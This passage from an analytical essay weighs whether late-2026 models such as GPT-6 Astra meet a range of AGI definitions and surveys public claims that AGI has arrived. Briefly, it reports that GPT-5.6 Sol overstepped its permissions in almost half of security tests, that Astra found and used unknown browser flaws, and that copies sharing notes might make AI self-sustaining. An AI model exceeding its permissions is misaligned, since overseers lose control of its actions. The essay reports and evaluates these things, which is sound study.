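On a two-axis chart, the curve starts fairly high on the left, drops around the level of an ordinary adult, and has a long, thin tail to the right. The newest models seem to have lengthened the tail more than they raised the rest of the curve. Artificial Analysis gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61, on its general index. Astra lost ground on a test of work from 44 occupations, on customer support and on long documents, but came close to full marks in mathematics.

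### Which definitions the models meet

| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | met, by their account since 2023 | breadth at a modest level is enough |
| Competent AGI, on the Levels of AGI grid | undecided | what share of tasks counts as "most" |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | undecided | whether efficient learning in small games carries over to the rest of life |
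| OpenAI's charter | probably missed | workflow automation at 41.4%, and agents that still need help with much of their research work |
| Legg's minimal AGI | missed | people can find weak points in an afternoon, and the test allows months |
| *A Definition of AGI* | missed, unless memory and vision have reached full marks | requires all ten abilities |
| METR | missed | requires expert work on nearly everything, including projects that take months |
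| Hassabis | missed | requires every human ability, including physical ones |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | missed | requires virtually all domains |

The grid's comparison group is skilled adults, but nearly every adult is skilled at seeing and remembering, so this placement carries over fairly well. The models would need to pass three of the seven open abilities to reach seven of 13, a bare majority. If "most" means nine in ten, they have already missed it, since two failures leave at most 11 of 13. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* marks the grid down for this sort of reason, because the grid states what future tests should be like but doesn't supply a set that anybody could run.

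Chollet's definition is the hardest to decide. Astra took about half as many moves per level as people did, which looks like very efficient learning. But the definition also takes into account a system's prior experience, and the move count leaves out Astra's training.

### Which danger regions they may have entered

Cyberattack is the clearest case, since OpenAI itself rates Astra as Critical. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from software flaws. During testing it also found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI limits the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, so the abilities available to the public sit some way to the left of the model's full abilities on the chart.

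The models are at the edge of the automated AI research region. Anthropic has declared its own threshold met, but it based that on expected progress, and today's systems mostly help researchers instead of replacing them. None of the results above tests skill at making pathogens, so they don't show whether the models belong in the pandemic AI region.

Self-sustaining AI is probably still out of reach for a single system if lasting memory is as weak as it seems, though copies that share notes might get around this. OpenAI reports that its models have become better at staying within their permissions. In its security tests, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped them in almost half of the cases, and Astra in none. This result reflects Astra's tendencies rather than its abilities, so it doesn't move Astra on either axis.

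### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Several prominent people said during 2026 that AGI already exists. In January the investment firm Sequoia Capital called agents that can work on long tasks "functionally AGI", and a few weeks later a comment in the journal *Nature* said the problem of creating AGI was solved. treeofwoe quotes both in *Well, That Happened Fast*. Sequoia's case depends on which tasks are counted, because its main evidence was METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software work. The *Nature* comment uses a summary rule under which a system must do "almost all cognitive tasks" that a person can. By the placement above, even the December models do at most 85% of them reliably, so the claim holds only if "almost all" is read generously, the list of tasks is different, or consistency matters less.

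Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made the claim twice. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start, grow and run a billion-dollar technology company, which was Fridman's test for AGI. Huang thought it now could, but he had in mind something like an app that becomes a sudden hit and fades after a few months. Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’* quotes him as putting the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". He had therefore reduced the test to an easy version of a single task.

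In September he wrote that "AGI has arrived" and credited GPT-6 Astra, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. At about the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, which makes these the hardest claims to assess. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before.

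In TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, the investor Marc Andreessen says that 99% of the time, AI gives him a better answer than almost any expert he has access to. That comparison group sets a high standard, since he can presumably reach very good experts. But the tasks are all questions he thinks of asking, and answering questions is only a small part of an expert's job.

Perhaps the most telling denial comes from Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, whose own benchmark produced the 99.9% score. He called Astra meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". He disagrees with Huang about the tasks, because he doesn't think closed puzzles can stand in for an open-ended world.

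Gary Marcus objects to both the tasks and the success threshold. In May, after METR's estimate for Claude Mythos had caused some alarm online, he argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a system that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and that skill at software isn't general intelligence. His example of a missing ability was watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. He also thinks much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters, not from better models, which would matter a great deal for a chart of bare models but doesn't matter for a chart of whole systems. When Huang made his September claim, Marcus replied with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. The two would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

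OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised a different doubt. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports his view that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour". No test score could settle that, because tests measure what a system can do and his claim is about what it is.

Few of these people disagree about what the models did on a given test. Toner would say the argument was bound to go this way. She thinks ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful sense in November 2022, so the word "general" stopped distinguishing one kind of system from another around then.

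### Changing one choice

The table shows what happens to breadth at the median when one choice changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Lowest breadth | Highest breadth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% (4 of 13) | 85% (11 of 13) |
| Judge vision by a single try | 38% (5 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| Wipe the model's reasoning after each move, as in the standard ARC test | 23% (3 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
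| Use only the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* | 40% (4 of 10) | 80% (8 of 10) |
| Add five physical tasks, all of which a model without a body fails | 22% (4 of 18) | 61% (11 of 18) |

Only the single-try change could reverse a verdict. If 96% to 98% on easy prompts is good enough, the models could still qualify as a Competent AGI even under the nine-in-ten reading, but they can't if they have to get easy prompts right every time. Someone who wants a draft to check will reasonably choose the first standard, while someone who wants to leave a system running overnight will choose the second.

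Anthropic's counterexample wouldn't change any of these figures, even if the model that found it went on sale tomorrow with other abilities no better than those of today's models. Mathematics already passes at the median. The result would extend the right tail of the curve, which doesn't affect a count of abilities at ordinary human level.
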